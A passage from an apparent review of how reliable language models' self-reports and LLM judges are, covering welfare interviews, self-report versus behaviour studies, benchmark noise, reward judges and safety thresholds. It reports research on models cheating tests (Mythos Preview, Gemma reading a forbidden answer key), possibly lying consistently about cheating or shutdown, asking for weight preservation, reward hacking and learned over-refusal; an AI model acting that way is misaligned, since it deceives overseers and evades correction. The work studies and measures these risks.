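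Testing with a leading interviewer resembles a proposal by Perez and Long. They reason that beliefs based on introspection should be hard to shift with outside evidence, just as someone who has stubbed a toe won't be persuaded that it doesn't hurt. They suggest showing a model studies that claim AI systems do or don't have some state, then comparing how much its self-reports and its other beliefs change. The comparison is important because a trained answer can also resist argument.

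Anthropic's card includes one direct check for scripted answers. When asked about its circumstances, Opus 4.6 began 54% of its answers with "This is a question I", whereas no five-word sequence appeared in more than 8% of Mythos Preview's answers. Anthropic cites this as one reason it is slightly more confident in the newer model's reports. The varied wording makes it less likely that Mythos Preview is reciting a fixed text, but training can also instil an opinion that a model then expresses in many ways.

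There is some evidence of such training effects. The models' self-rated sentiment jumped with Claude Opus 4.5, the first model whose training relied heavily on Anthropic's constitution, a document describing how Claude should behave. Anthropic doesn't claim to have shown that this training caused the jump. Mythos Preview said in 83% of interviews that training might have made its self-reports unreliable.

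### The Eleos assessment and newer system cards

Eleos AI Research, an outside organisation, assessed two intermediate versions of Mythos Preview through 259 manual interviews and automated tests. According to its summary in the system card, the model was significantly less suggestible than Claude Opus 4 on AI welfare topics. It consistently asked for the same three changes to itself: lasting memories, more self-knowledge and a weaker tendency to hedge.

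The model's answer about consciousness depended on how hard the interviewer pressed. Its first answer expressed uncertainty, but it usually gave a qualified yes when pushed for something more definite. A researcher who repeated only the opening question would have found a stable answer and missed the qualified yes.

Eleos also found that the model's behaviour and stated beliefs closely reflected the part of the constitution about Claude's nature. We would expect this if training had supplied the answers, but it doesn't rule out introspection, because training could have changed the model's states along with its descriptions of them. The agreement between Eleos and Anthropic makes it less likely that either team's findings resulted from how it asked its questions. But both teams interviewed versions of the same trained model, so their agreement can't show whether the answers came from a persona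 or from introspection.

Newer cards report similar or greater consistency. Anthropic describes Claude Opus 5's self-rated sentiment as among the highest and most consistent of any model it has evaluated. It also calls Mythos 5.1's ratings highly consistent and reports that Mythos 5's welfare results were similar to those of previous models. Martorell and Bianchi note that the card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports at most moderate correlations between numeric sentiment ratings and emotion probes. Anthropic took those probe readings only after the question, which is when Martorell and Bianchi found the stronger association.

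Researchers can more easily check some other self-reports, such as how certain a model says it is. The Opus 5 card mentions a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure about. A model that describes its mood consistently may still misreport its certainty.

### Reports about cheating, deception and shutdown

The self-reports that matter for safety are often about what a model would do, such as whether it would cheat on a task, deceive a user or accept being shut down. Consistency is even weaker evidence here, because a model might have an incentive to give the same false answer every time. Perez and Long warn that a system trained to maximise reward could misreport its states as a means to an end, for example by claiming it will feel sad unless the user helps with its task. A model that was prepared to cheat could deny it for a similar reason,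 and if it did so every time, it would pass any consistency test.

If a model answers no to "Would you cheat?" in each of 50 fresh conversations, its flip rate is zero, and one can be 95% confident that it would answer yes less than 6% of the time. That limit applies only to its answers, and the model could still cheat more than 6% of the time.

The evidence on shutdown comes from small or indirect tests. Mythos Preview was positive about its eventual replacement in all three of its long interviews, but a model that objected in a third of such interviews would still have about a 30% chance of not objecting in any of three. Eleos found that the model reliably asked for its weights to be preserved after deprecation. This is compatible with accepting replacement, but it shows that the model's answer depends on what "shutdown" involves. In Hung's preference study, described earlier, models differed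 consistently over human oversight but not over the deletion of their weights.

A model's disposition to cheat can also depend on what has just happened. In *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026) repeatedly rejected Gemma 3 27B's answers. The model expressed more frustration and broke more rules, and how often it read an answer key it wasn't supposed to use rose by 38 percentage points. Anthropic found a related pattern in Mythos Preview, where internal activity associated with desperation built up over repeated failures and dropped once the model found a way to cheat the test.

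Asking a model about cheating in a fresh conversation measures its answer in a state where it may be least likely to cheat. Jhaveri and colleagues make the same point about behavioural evaluations, which usually start with a model that has no history of failure. If the model's answer changed after ten rejections, a consistency test would count the change as unreliability, even though the new answer might be more accurate. The test would give a better score to a model that kept answering "never", even if that answer was wrong.

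A model that gives frustrated answers after a series of rejections may also be continuing the tone of its earlier remarks. Jhaveri and colleagues tested for this by fine-tuning Gemma on its own narrated solutions, then giving the original and fine-tuned models identical conversation histories. The fine-tuned model showed less frustration and broke fewer rules, so the text of the conversation can't fully explain the frustration. Jhaveri and colleagues also require that different measures of a state agree and that the state predicts behaviour outside the setting that produced it. They describe their results, which come from this one model, as preliminary.

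## Whether consistent self-reports predict behaviour

A model's statement that it wouldn't cheat or deceive matters mainly for what it implies about the model's behaviour. Researchers can test whether such statements predict behaviour by measuring both and correlating them, but noise in either measurement weakens the correlation.

### How noise limits a correlation

Suppose researchers score many models on a caution questionnaire ($X$) and on how cautiously they act ($Y$). If the errors in the two scores are unrelated, noise adds to both variances but leaves the covariance unchanged. The observed correlation is then

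$$r_{XY}=\rho_{XY}\sqrt{r_{XX}\,r_{YY}},$$

where $\rho_{XY}$ is the correlation between the true scores, and $r_{XX}$ and $r_{YY}$ are the reliabilities. A true correlation of 0.5 with reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.8 appears as 0.5 × √0.48, or about 0.35. Psychologists call this shrinkage attenuation. Dividing 0.35 by √0.48 undoes it, a correction that Charles Spearman published in 1904.

With these reliabilities, even a perfect relationship would appear as a correlation of only 0.69. Reliability therefore limits how well self-reports can predict behaviour, but high reliability doesn't guarantee that they predict it at all. If the true correlation is zero, perfectly reliable scores will also correlate at zero. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), every model said in every run that it was strongly committed to complying, while compliance under pressure ranged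 from 94% for GLM to 97% for Gemma. The reports were almost identical across models and runs, so they couldn't predict which models would break the rules.

### A questionnaire built for language models

Jung and colleagues found that scores on human questionnaires didn't predict models' behaviour, but those questionnaires may describe the wrong traits. Juan Manuel Contreras tested this in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* by writing 300 items about things models visibly do, such as adding disclaimers or refusing harmless requests. There were 240 statements to rate from 1 to 5 and 60 scenarios with four possible responses. Each of 25 models from 17 developers answered every item 30 times, in fresh conversations at temperature 1.

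A factor analysis, which groups statements whose answers vary together, found five traits, and 100 of the 240 statements were kept to measure them. The models' average scores from the first 15 runs correlated at 0.965 or higher with those from the last 15 on every trait.

To measure behaviour, Contreras sent each model 20 everyday requests, five times each, that invited the relevant behaviour without requiring it. A request for restaurant recommendations, for example, lets a bold model be opinionated. A group of 151 people rated a sample of 300 of the 2,500 replies on the five traits. Three LLM judges also rated the full set, but each skipped replies from its own developer's models.

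| Trait | Retest correlation, self-report | Reliability of human ratings | Ceiling | Observed correlation | Corrected for noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.991 | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| Deference | 0.965 | 0.31 | 0.55 | −0.10 | −0.18 |
| Guardedness | 0.975 | 0.62 | 0.78 | −0.14 | −0.18 |
| Boldness | 0.992 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Verbosity | 0.994 | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.71 |

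The observed correlations averaged 0.09 (95% interval −0.07 to 0.18), while the ceilings averaged about 0.65. Self-reports failed most clearly on guardedness, because people rated it most reliably and the LLM judges largely agreed with them. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Verbosity was the exception, although self-reported verbosity correlated at only 0.12 with the number of words a model wrote.

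With 25 models, the figures for single traits are imprecise. The interval for verbosity, for example, runs from −0.18 to 0.70, so the evidence is much stronger for the average across traits than for any single trait.

If models use the scale differently, a ranking based on their self-reports could also be wrong, even if each report is fairly accurate. A model that agrees it gives more background than users ask for may be right, but it has no information about how much background other models give.

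Results also differed by rater, with self-reported responsiveness correlating at 0.53 with the LLM judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's. Contreras treats the difference as suggestive because it rests on a single test with a p-value of 0.04. If the difference is real, researchers who check self-reports only against LLM judges could mistake a shared bias for accuracy.

### Intentions aimed at a specific act

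Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) found in *The Personality Illusion* that models trained to follow instructions gave more stable self-reports than base models, but these reports didn't reliably predict the trained models' behaviour. Only about 24% of the links between traits and behaviour were statistically significant. Of those, 52% ran in the direction expected from research on people, compared with 50% expected by chance.

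Broad traits predict specific acts poorly in people too, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20, while people's intentions correlate with their behaviour at about 0.47. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared the Big Five with questionnaires based on the theory of planned behaviour, which measure attitudes and intentions towards one act in one situation. For example, such a questionnaire measures whether a model intends to turn over cards carefully in a particular game, rather than whether it is cautious in general.

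The researchers gave 11 models four tasks:

- a card game in which turning over more cards brings more reward and more risk
- moral dilemmas that the model answers again after seeing an opposing opinion (sycophancy)
- factual questions on which it states its confidence, then reviews it (honesty)
- a word-association test for stereotypes (implicit bias)

Each questionnaire concerned one of two contrasting policies, such as avoiding losses or seeking gains. Combining the two policies with 27 mixes of temperature, random seed and system prompt gave about 54 runs per model and task. The correlations were calculated within each model, so differences between models don't affect them. The questionnaire and task were in the same conversation in one design and in separate conversations in the other.

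| Task and scale | Correlation with behaviour, shared | Correlation with behaviour, separate | Self-reports, shared against separate | Behaviour, shared against separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty, attitude | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy, intention | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.59 | −0.02 |
| Card game, intention | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias, intention | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.52 | 0.98 |

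In shared conversations, the average correlation was 0.40 across the first three tasks, within the range of 0.25 to 0.50 that the researchers cite for people. It excludes implicit bias because the theory covers only deliberate behaviour. Including implicit bias lowers the average to 0.25. The best Big Five scales reached only 0.06 to 0.07 on the same three tasks.

In separate conversations, the link between self-reports and behaviour disappeared for sycophancy and weakened for honesty. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 (from 0.75 to 0.65) and Llama 3.3 70B (from 0.38 to 0.66) kept a clearly positive correlation overall. The correlation for Qwen3 235B fell from 0.72 to −0.14.

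The results from separate conversations are harder to interpret because of how behaviour was scored. Kocielnik and colleagues scored it by how well it fitted the policy in the questionnaire, but a model acting in a separate conversation can't see that policy. A positive correlation may then mean only that the model gave stronger endorsement to the policy it follows anyway than to the other one. That would still be accurate self-description, but it would provide roughly one comparison per model and task rather than 54.

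This could also explain the negative correlation for implicit bias. A model would get a strongly negative score if it endorsed unbiased sorting but made the same stereotyped associations under either policy. Kocielnik and colleagues instead suggest a parallel with people, in whom trying to suppress a bias can strengthen it. They call the honesty result provisional because the two honesty policies aren't true opposites and don't allow the same check as the others.

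### Self-knowledge or agreement with text already in view

The attenuation formula assumes that errors in the two measures are unrelated. This assumption fails when the self-report and the behaviour are measured in the same conversation. A model might say by chance that it will stand firm, then stand firm because that answer is in the transcript. The two can then correlate even if the self-report would not otherwise predict the behaviour, and the correlation can exceed the maximum the formula allows.

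The sycophancy results support this explanation. Models gave fairly similar self-reports in the two designs, but their behaviour in one was unrelated to their behaviour in the other. For Qwen3 235B, the two sets of behaviour had a correlation of −0.96, which is far too strong for random variation. The questionnaire seems to have changed how the models acted. A safety test that puts the questionnaire and the behavioural task in one conversation could therefore underestimate how sycophantic a model is with users who never give it the questionnaire.

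The experiment doesn't show whether the models were following their own answers or the policy described in the questions. Researchers could test this by keeping the questions and replacing the answers with opposite ones. If the models followed the planted answers, they would be conforming to the text. If they still behaved as they had originally said they would, that would be better evidence of self-knowledge.

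However, models don't always act on text in their context. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) put each model's own ranking of 16 values into its system prompt before giving it moral dilemmas. The model's choices often matched the ranking less well than without it. A ranking of 16 abstract values is probably harder to apply than a stated plan for a card game.

When Kocielnik and colleagues assigned the models 30 personas, self-reports became more consistent between conversations in 75% of the combinations of model and task, but no model regained a positive correlation between its self-reports and its behaviour.

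### Stated and revealed preferences

Economists distinguish the preferences people state from those their choices reveal. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, applied the distinction to language models. They asked 23 general questions, each in ten paraphrases, then gave the models specific scenarios. The share of answers that favoured a principle differed between the general questions and the scenarios by an average of 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. They left out Claude 3.7 Sonnet because it stayed neutral on 84% of the general questions.

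These figures are weak evidence of inconsistency, because the scenarios often didn't match the general questions. GPT-4.1 accepted sacrificing one life to save five, then refused to steer a car into two people to save five. Gu and colleagues count this as a deviation, although the general question involved sacrificing only one life. Another general question was whether people put looks before money when choosing a partner, but in the scenarios the model chose a partner as "Peter" or "Kate". A model can consistently give one answer about people in general and make a different choice in the role of a particular person.

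The scenarios were also hypothetical, as Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Revealed Preferences*. In their study, 20 models had to carry out the tasks they chose. The models showed stable patterns, such as a tendency to choose the shorter version of a tedious task, so there is consistent behaviour that self-reports could predict.

The size of the gap also depends on the answers researchers allow. When Mahajan and colleagues let models give neutral answers to the general questions but not to the dilemmas, the correlation for Llama 3.1 405B rose from about 0.2 to 0.7, because dropping the neutral answers removed its weakest preferences. When models could be neutral in both parts, the correlation fell to zero or below for many of them, because few clear choices remained to rank.

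*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used more closely matched measures of self-report and behaviour. Models diagnosed patients as ill or healthy, or deferred the decision. They also stated how bad a missed illness, a false alarm and a deferral would be. Combined with a model's own estimates of the probability of illness, these stated values implied its actual decision in 24% to 60% of cases. Values inferred from the models' choices did so in 61% to 82%, but they had an advantage because the researchers fitted them to those same decisions. Even so, 24% is very low when there are only three options.

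### Noise, mismatched measures or separate learning

Noise in self-reports explains little of the gap between self-reports and behaviour. The scores in Contreras's study were almost perfectly repeatable, and correcting for noise left four of the five correlations small. Noise matters more for verbosity, where unreliable human ratings may hide a strong relationship, and for the card game, where self-reports in the two designs correlated at only 0.23.

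Another explanation is that the questionnaire and the task measure different things. This fits the comparison by Gu and colleagues, and it may explain why Big Five scores predicted so little while questions about a specific act predicted more. Contreras found that even two kinds of question about the same behaviours, statements and scenarios, ranked the models in unrelated orders, with an average correlation of −0.07. But such a mismatch can't easily explain why models misdescribed the trade-offs in their own diagnoses.

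The remaining possibility is that models learn a stable self-description separately from how they act. Developers can train a model to call itself careful without making it more careful. *Says Block, Still Acts* (2026) offers some evidence for this. Changes to a model's activations that strongly altered its explicit safety judgments had much weaker effects on which action it preferred.

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) provides the best evidence that models learn self-reports and behaviour separately. Blandfort and Pawar had nine models, three of them both with and without reasoning, predict their own behaviour in nine evaluations. One prediction, for example, was how often they would abandon a correct answer in each school subject. The predictions were reliable under resampling, but when the models had only a description of the situation, their predictions correlated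 with their behaviour at 0.04.

Showing the models the exact test questions, which removes much of the mismatch, raised the correlation to 0.24. But asking what "capable AI agents in general" would do gave a correlation of 0.28, and using other models' predictions about themselves gave 0.35. The models seem to have learned how AI assistants usually behave but to know little about how they differ from other assistants. Questions about "you" also produced more flattering answers, lowering the predicted rates of harmful behaviour by 15 percentage points.

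The 0.04 is low partly because Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would never give in, whatever the subject, and Blandfort and Pawar score a constant prediction as zero. This objection applies less to the 0.24.

Separate learning also suggests a remedy: training models on records of their own behaviour. When Blandfort and Pawar trained four models this way, the models became better at predicting the behaviours in the records, but the improvement did not transfer broadly to other behaviours. The training also changed how the models behaved, so their predictions partly described how they had acted before it.

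## What unreliability does to evaluations, and how to design around it

The harm from unreliable answers depends on how people use them. Random variation between runs largely averages out over thousands of answers, but it can decide the outcome when someone acts on a single verdict. Errors that recur on every run affect both the average and the single verdict.

### Stable totals from unstable items

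*ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) tested models on 9,045 questions that call for a list of facts, such as the awards a film has won. An LLM judge scored the answers of three Claude models five times at a temperature of 0.7. Between 10% and 14% of the answers got a different score in at least one run, but no model's overall score moved by more than 0.0017 on a scale from 0 to 1.

If the errors on different items are independent, an average over 9,045 answers has about 95 times less noise than a single score, because upward and downward errors cancel.

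Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, counted such changes on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult prompts. GPT-4.1 compared the same two models' answers three times at temperature 0. The overall scores were 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 out of 100, but the verdict (win, loss or tie) changed on an average of 21.2% of prompts between any two runs. Of the 105 prompts whose verdict changed between the first two runs, 56 moved towards one model and 49 towards the other.

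Smaller samples leave more noise in the total. In *MÖVE*, a benchmark for the German public sector, Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) ran their judge ten times on 200 samples per task. The 95% intervals for the average scores were 0.009 to 0.021 wide, about as wide as the gaps between neighbouring models. Those gaps are small because the 39 models fall within a range of 0.32 for summarization and 0.21 for question answering, which makes the average gaps 0.008 and 0.006.

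The difference between the two benchmarks comes mostly from the number of samples. Individual scores in the German study had a standard deviation of about 0.05 between runs. With 9,045 samples, that much noise would give an interval only about 0.002 wide. Even then, some models would be too close to separate, such as the two in *ListQA* that are 0.001 apart.

Averaging over items doesn't remove an error that affects all of them. When Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran used four different judges on Claude Opus 4.6's answers, the overall score ranged from 0.345 to 0.362, a spread about 20 times as wide as the one across the five reruns. They conclude that the choice of judge hardly affects model rankings, but they tried the other judges on only one model's answers, so their results can't show how a new judge would rank several models.

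### What majority voting can fix

When individual verdicts matter, a simple remedy is to run the judge several times and take the most common verdict. Suppose there are two possible verdicts, the runs are independent, and the judge gives its usual verdict with probability $p$. A majority of $n$ runs, with $n$ odd, gives that verdict with probability

$$\sum_{k>n/2}\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}.$$

| Usual verdict in one run | Majority of 3 | Majority of 11 |
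|---|---|---|
| 55% | 57% | 63% |
| 70% | 78% | 92% |
| 86% | 95% | 99.8% |

Voting works well when the judge already leans clearly one way. If the judge picks one answer 55% of the time, it takes about 270 votes for the majority to favor that answer 95% of the time, and so slight a lean is probably not worth measuring. Calling such an item a tie takes fewer votes and is more informative. Yagubyan's trial counts show the same pattern, with three votes enough to settle some items and 50 too few to settle others.

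A majority vote over repeated runs makes a judge's usual verdict more likely, whether or not that verdict is right. Suppose a judge gives its usual verdict in 86% of runs, and that verdict is right for 90 essays and wrong for ten. A single run gets about 79 of the 100 essays right, a majority of three gets about 86, and unlimited votes get 90. For the ten essays where the usual verdict is wrong, three votes raise the chance of an error from 86% to 95%. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) points out that variance components alone can't predict a vote's accuracy, because it also depends on how often the runs split evenly and whether they tend towards the right answer.

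Voting also helps only if the runs vary. Five votes at temperature 0 may be five copies of one answer. Votes from different judges are less alike, but the judges can still share a bias.

### Averaging over wordings

For numerical scores, the equivalent of voting is averaging. Suppose differences in answer quality have a variance of 1.0. The wording of the instructions favours some answers over others, with a variance of 0.3, and reruns add 0.2. If a judge scores every answer under $k$ wordings with $n$ runs of each, the reliability of the average is

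$$R=\frac{1.0}{1.0+\frac{0.3}{k}+\frac{0.2}{kn}}.$$

| Design | Calls per answer | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| One wording, one run | 1 | 0.67 |
| One wording, ten runs | 10 | 0.76 |
| Five wordings, one run each | 5 | 0.91 |
| Ten wordings, one run each | 10 | 0.95 |

Five calls with different wordings give much more reliable scores than ten calls with the same wording. Rerunning a single wording cannot raise reliability above 1.0/1.3, or 0.77, even though two ten-run averages under that wording would correlate at 0.98.

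In real evaluations, differences between judges may cause more error than wording alone. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, examined 141 items from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, with three judges. Differences between judges, including how they reacted to particular items and wordings, accounted for 73% of the variance in the benchmark's average score. Wording by itself and reruns each accounted for less than 0.5%. These shares are rough because there were only three judges, but the pattern held when Messing left out any one of them.

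Messing projected that using three wordings and three judges instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Using five wordings, three judges and eight runs of each combination would cost 120 times as much as the basic design and reduce the error by only another 5%. Messing recommends a small pilot study to find out which source of error is largest before paying for a full evaluation.

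### How many questions and judges a benchmark needs

Benchmarks usually compare models rather than individual answers. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, therefore treated the system under test as the object of measurement. The main study covered 42 systems, made from 14 models with three prompt configurations each. Nine judges scored their answers from 0 to 5, three times each. For comparing systems, the error variance is

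$$\sigma^2_\delta=\frac{\sigma^2_{si}}{n_i}+\frac{\sigma^2_{sj}}{n_j}+\frac{\sigma^2_{sij}}{n_in_j}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{n_in_jn_r},$$

where $s$ stands for system, $i$ for item and $j$ for judge, and $n_i$, $n_j$ and $n_r$ are the numbers of items, judges and runs. The second term, $\sigma^2_{sj}$, comes from judges that favour particular systems more than other judges do. It isn't divided by $n_i$, so more questions can't reduce it. With one judge and unlimited questions, reliability only approaches

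$$\frac{\sigma^2_s}{\sigma^2_s+\sigma^2_{sj}}.$$

This ceiling depends on which judges the researcher considers acceptable. The panel of nine included an old model, a deliberately weak one, and a duplicate accessed through another provider. Without those three, the ceilings were much higher:

| Questions from | Ceiling, all nine judges | Ceiling, six current judges | Current judges needed for 0.8 |
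|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.60 | 0.80 | 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 3 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.79 | 0.92 | 1 |
| Set chosen to separate systems | 0.75 | 0.93 | 1 |

The last column assumes 30 questions and three runs. MT-Bench's ceiling with current judges is 0.798 before rounding, so one judge can't reach 0.8 no matter how many questions are used.

The scoring method also mattered. On matched material, replacing Anand's general rubric with MT-Bench's own instructions, scale and reference answers reduced the number of judges needed from 18 to 3. When judges compared answers in pairs, the ceiling rose to 0.986, although this test covered only 11 systems and four judges. But pairwise comparison brought back position bias. A system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, which is larger than the median improvement of 7.0 points in the 53 published comparisons Anand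 collected.

Anand also estimated the smallest statistically significant difference between two systems. For MT-Bench's 80 questions, with one judge from the panel of nine, it was 0.54 points on the 0-to-5 scale. All 17 MT-Bench improvements that Anand found in published papers were smaller, with a median of 0.17. But this threshold counts a judge's preference for particular systems as error, so an improvement below it may be repeatable with the original judge and still fail to generalise to others. The threshold is lenient in one respect, because a true difference of exactly that size would reach significance only about half the time.

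For a fixed number of calls, the best designs in Anand's data always used a single run. With 120 calls per system on MT-Bench, for example, the best choice was 30 questions, four judges and one run. Repeating a run reduces only the last term of the error, while adding a question or judge also reduces other terms.

Higher reliability brought only a limited gain in accuracy. On a set of summaries with expert ratings, going from one judge and 10 items to nine judges and 50 items raised reliability from 0.71 to 0.96. The rank correlation with the expert ratings rose from 0.60 to 0.71 and stopped improving before the largest designs.

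### Sharing the work among judges

Having every judge score every answer multiplies the number of judge calls. *CyclicJudge* proposes rotating the judges instead, so that each one scores an equal share of the answers. This takes no more calls than using a single judge. If one judge is two points too strict on average and another is two points too lenient, their errors cancel in the total.

Zhu and colleagues compared four ways of allocating five judge calls per MT-Bench question. For each, they counted how often the top-ranked of five models differed from the model that ranked first when they used all the judges and all the data.

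| Design | Different leader |
|---|---|
| One judge scores five answers | 51% |
| A randomly chosen judge scores each of five answers | 33% |
| Five judges score one answer | 27% |
| Five judges each score a different answer | 20% |

The 51% comes from judges favouring different models, since strictness alone doesn't change a ranking. Qwen 2.5 7B tied for first when it judged itself, while each of the other four judges ranked it last.

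Rotating five judges across five of the model's answers is better than having them all score one answer, because it also averages over differences between the answers. The advantage disappears for models whose answers hardly vary in quality.

Rotation doesn't remove biases that the whole panel shares. The study's reference ranking came from the same panel, so the 20% measures disagreement with the panel, not with the truth. The five judges were also the five models being ranked, so the reference ranking includes any self-preference.

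### Leaderboards

A model's rank can change even when its overall score moves by only a point. Yorke placed GPT-4.1 mini among 27 other models using Arena-Hard's scoring method, and it ranked 11th, 7th and 11th in three identical runs. Several models ranked near it were within about two points of each other.

Rankings were steadier in *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026), in which four judges compared ten models on three benchmarks, ten times each, at temperature 0. The main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, changed about 5% of its verdicts, but the same models always made the top three, top five and so on. The ten models covered a wide range of ability, which probably made them easier to rank than Yorke's 28. Stability also depended on the judge. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its Arena-Hard verdicts, while the two Claude Sonnet judges varied so much that about half of their pairs of runs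 produced a different top three or top five.

Even with Gemini as the judge, four to six of the nine pairs of neighbouring models were statistically indistinguishable. Ayyagari attributes this to the limited number of prompts, which would be a problem even with a perfectly repeatable judge. Changing the judge could also reverse results that had held in every rerun. Of 15 expected results, such as a newer model beating its predecessor, 12 held in all ten of Gemini's runs but only eight held for every judge.

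Sorting models by score creates another error, the winner's curse. Suppose ten models are equally good and each score has a standard error of one point. The top score will on average be 1.5 points too high, because it belongs to the luckiest model. As *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) explains, the standard error of a single model's score doesn't capture this selection effect. Rerunning the winner on the same questions removes only the luck in the runs, while testing it on new questions also removes the luck in which questions the benchmark included.

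Dalerci and colleagues recommend reading most of their rankings as broad tiers. For question answering, they couldn't separate the top model from 15 others. They counted two models as different only if their confidence intervals didn't overlap, which is a stricter test than necessary. Since every model answered the same questions, comparing the models question by question could separate some of them.

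### Judges as training rewards

Developers also train models by rewarding answers that a judge accepts. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and noise. Noise favours no particular behaviour, so it should mostly cancel out over many updates. A bias rewards the same fault every time, and a model can learn to exploit it. The experiments in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) fit the prediction that noise mainly slows learning as long as the reward still tends to favour right answers. But the paper also notes that real judges' errors are neither uniform nor independent.

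Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, studied what a model learns from a judge's repeatable errors. They trained two small models to answer factual questions or reply "I don't know". When the judge's errors had no pattern, the models memorised individual mistakes and learned nothing general from them. One artificial grader accepted about 35% of possible wrong answers according to an arbitrary fixed rule. After training, the grader accepted 83% to 85% of a model's wrong answers to training questions, but only 35% to 36% of its wrong answers to new questions, which is about the rate expected by chance.

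Judge errors that followed a pattern spread to new questions. A strict Qwen judge rejected 11 of 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. Llama 3.1 8B, trained with that judge, then refused to name 98% of the former-state capitals it could name before training, although none of those questions had appeared in training. When the researchers prevented it from replying "I don't know", it got 94% of the refused capitals right.

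Twelve verdicts among 750 training questions were enough to cause this. In a copy of the judge's verdicts from a more lenient setting, the model refused 5% of questions about the new capitals when those 12 verdicts were all set to "accept", and 90% when they were all set to "reject". The model's overall accuracy and rate of "I don't know" replies didn't reveal the problem.

Repeated calls wouldn't have helped, because the judge gave "Rome", as the capital of the Roman Republic, a 96% chance of being correct, and its cutoff accepted only answers above 98%. A majority vote of five judges didn't help either, because they were similarly uncertain and rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 answers. These results come from one kind of task and models with 7 billion to 8 billion parameters, but they are still a good reason to check a reward judge's errors separately for each type of question.

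Noise matters more when each verdict becomes a permanent training label. If Yorke's judge labelled every prompt once, about a fifth of the labels would depend on which run produced them.

### Safety thresholds

In safety testing, both the model's behaviour and the judge's verdict can vary. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that models' decisions on whether to refuse harmful requests flipped at an average rate of 7.8% at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1. It also reports that testing each prompt only once misclassifies 7.6% of prompts.

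Rare failures are easy to miss. If a model gives a harmful answer on 1% of attempts at a prompt, a single test misses it 99% of the time. An evaluator needs about 300 independent attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Someone who tries the prompt 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

A majority vote over the model's answers to the same prompt is the wrong method here, because each answer should count. If the model complies with a harmful request 10% of the time, at least two of three answers will be safe in 97% of tests, and a vote would record the model as safe. Voting makes sense for repeated verdicts on one answer, where the goal is to decide whether that answer is harmful.

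Counting every failure makes the judge's false alarms more important. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of safe answers will flag about three in 300, even if the model never fails. A practical approach is to collect many answers, run the judge again on those it flags, and have a person check any it flags twice. A person should also check a sample of the answers the judge passed, because rechecking flagged answers won't find harmful ones the judge missed.

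Whether a model meets a release threshold can also depend on which run is used. If the threshold were 53, the model with Yorke's scores would fail on the first run and pass on the next two. Retrying until a model passes makes undeserved passes more likely. A model whose true score is one standard error below the threshold passes 16% of the time on one attempt, but about 40% of the time if it gets three. Evaluators can avoid this by fixing the number of runs in advance and requiring the whole confidence interval, not just the average, to be above the threshold.

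### Validation protocols and reporting advice

Norman and colleagues propose a five-step "Minimum Viable Validation Protocol" for LLM judges:

1. Report agreement with human labels corrected for chance, such as kappa, alongside raw agreement.
2. Show each pair of answers in both orders and report position bias.
3. Measure retest reliability over at least three runs at temperature 0, with response caching switched off.
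4. Test the judge on at least two benchmarks, one based on people's preferences and one on correct answers.
5. If retest reliability exceeds 0.95, check that position bias is below 0.10 before calling the judge reliable.

The warning about caching is important. In Anand's study, 99.8% of the repeats were at first stored copies of earlier responses.

The protocol tests repeatability and adds two checks that repetition can't replace, but it has some gaps. It uses only one wording of the instructions, so it can't detect errors that depend on the wording. Repeats at temperature 0 provide little evidence of how a judge will behave at a higher temperature. The protocol limits position bias only for very consistent judges, although a judge with a retest reliability of 0.90 can be just as biased.

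Other recommendations fill some of these gaps:

| Source | Repeats | What else to vary | What to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yorke | Every setup at least twice | A few plausible instructions, chosen in advance | Changes in the total and in individual verdicts |
| Ayyagari | At least five | Judges | Flip rates, and which neighbouring ranks are distinguishable |
| Anand | Say whether there were any | Judges before more questions | The judge panel and the smallest detectable difference |
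| Messing | A few, in a pilot | Whatever varies in actual use | Each source's share of the error |

Repeated runs are necessary to measure a judge's run-to-run noise, but they are often a poor way to reduce it. Anand's finding that a single run is best therefore doesn't contradict the advice to run a judge three or five times. Evaluators can repeat a small sample to estimate the noise, then use the rest of the budget for more questions, judges or wordings.

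Evaluators also shouldn't choose a setup for its low flip rate alone. When Yorke asked for a label without reasoning, identical reruns changed 5.6% of outcomes, compared with 21.2% with reasoning. But the proportion of ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5%, so the judge was more consistent partly because it distinguished between fewer answers. Comparing the ties with human verdicts on the same pairs would show whether the ties were right.

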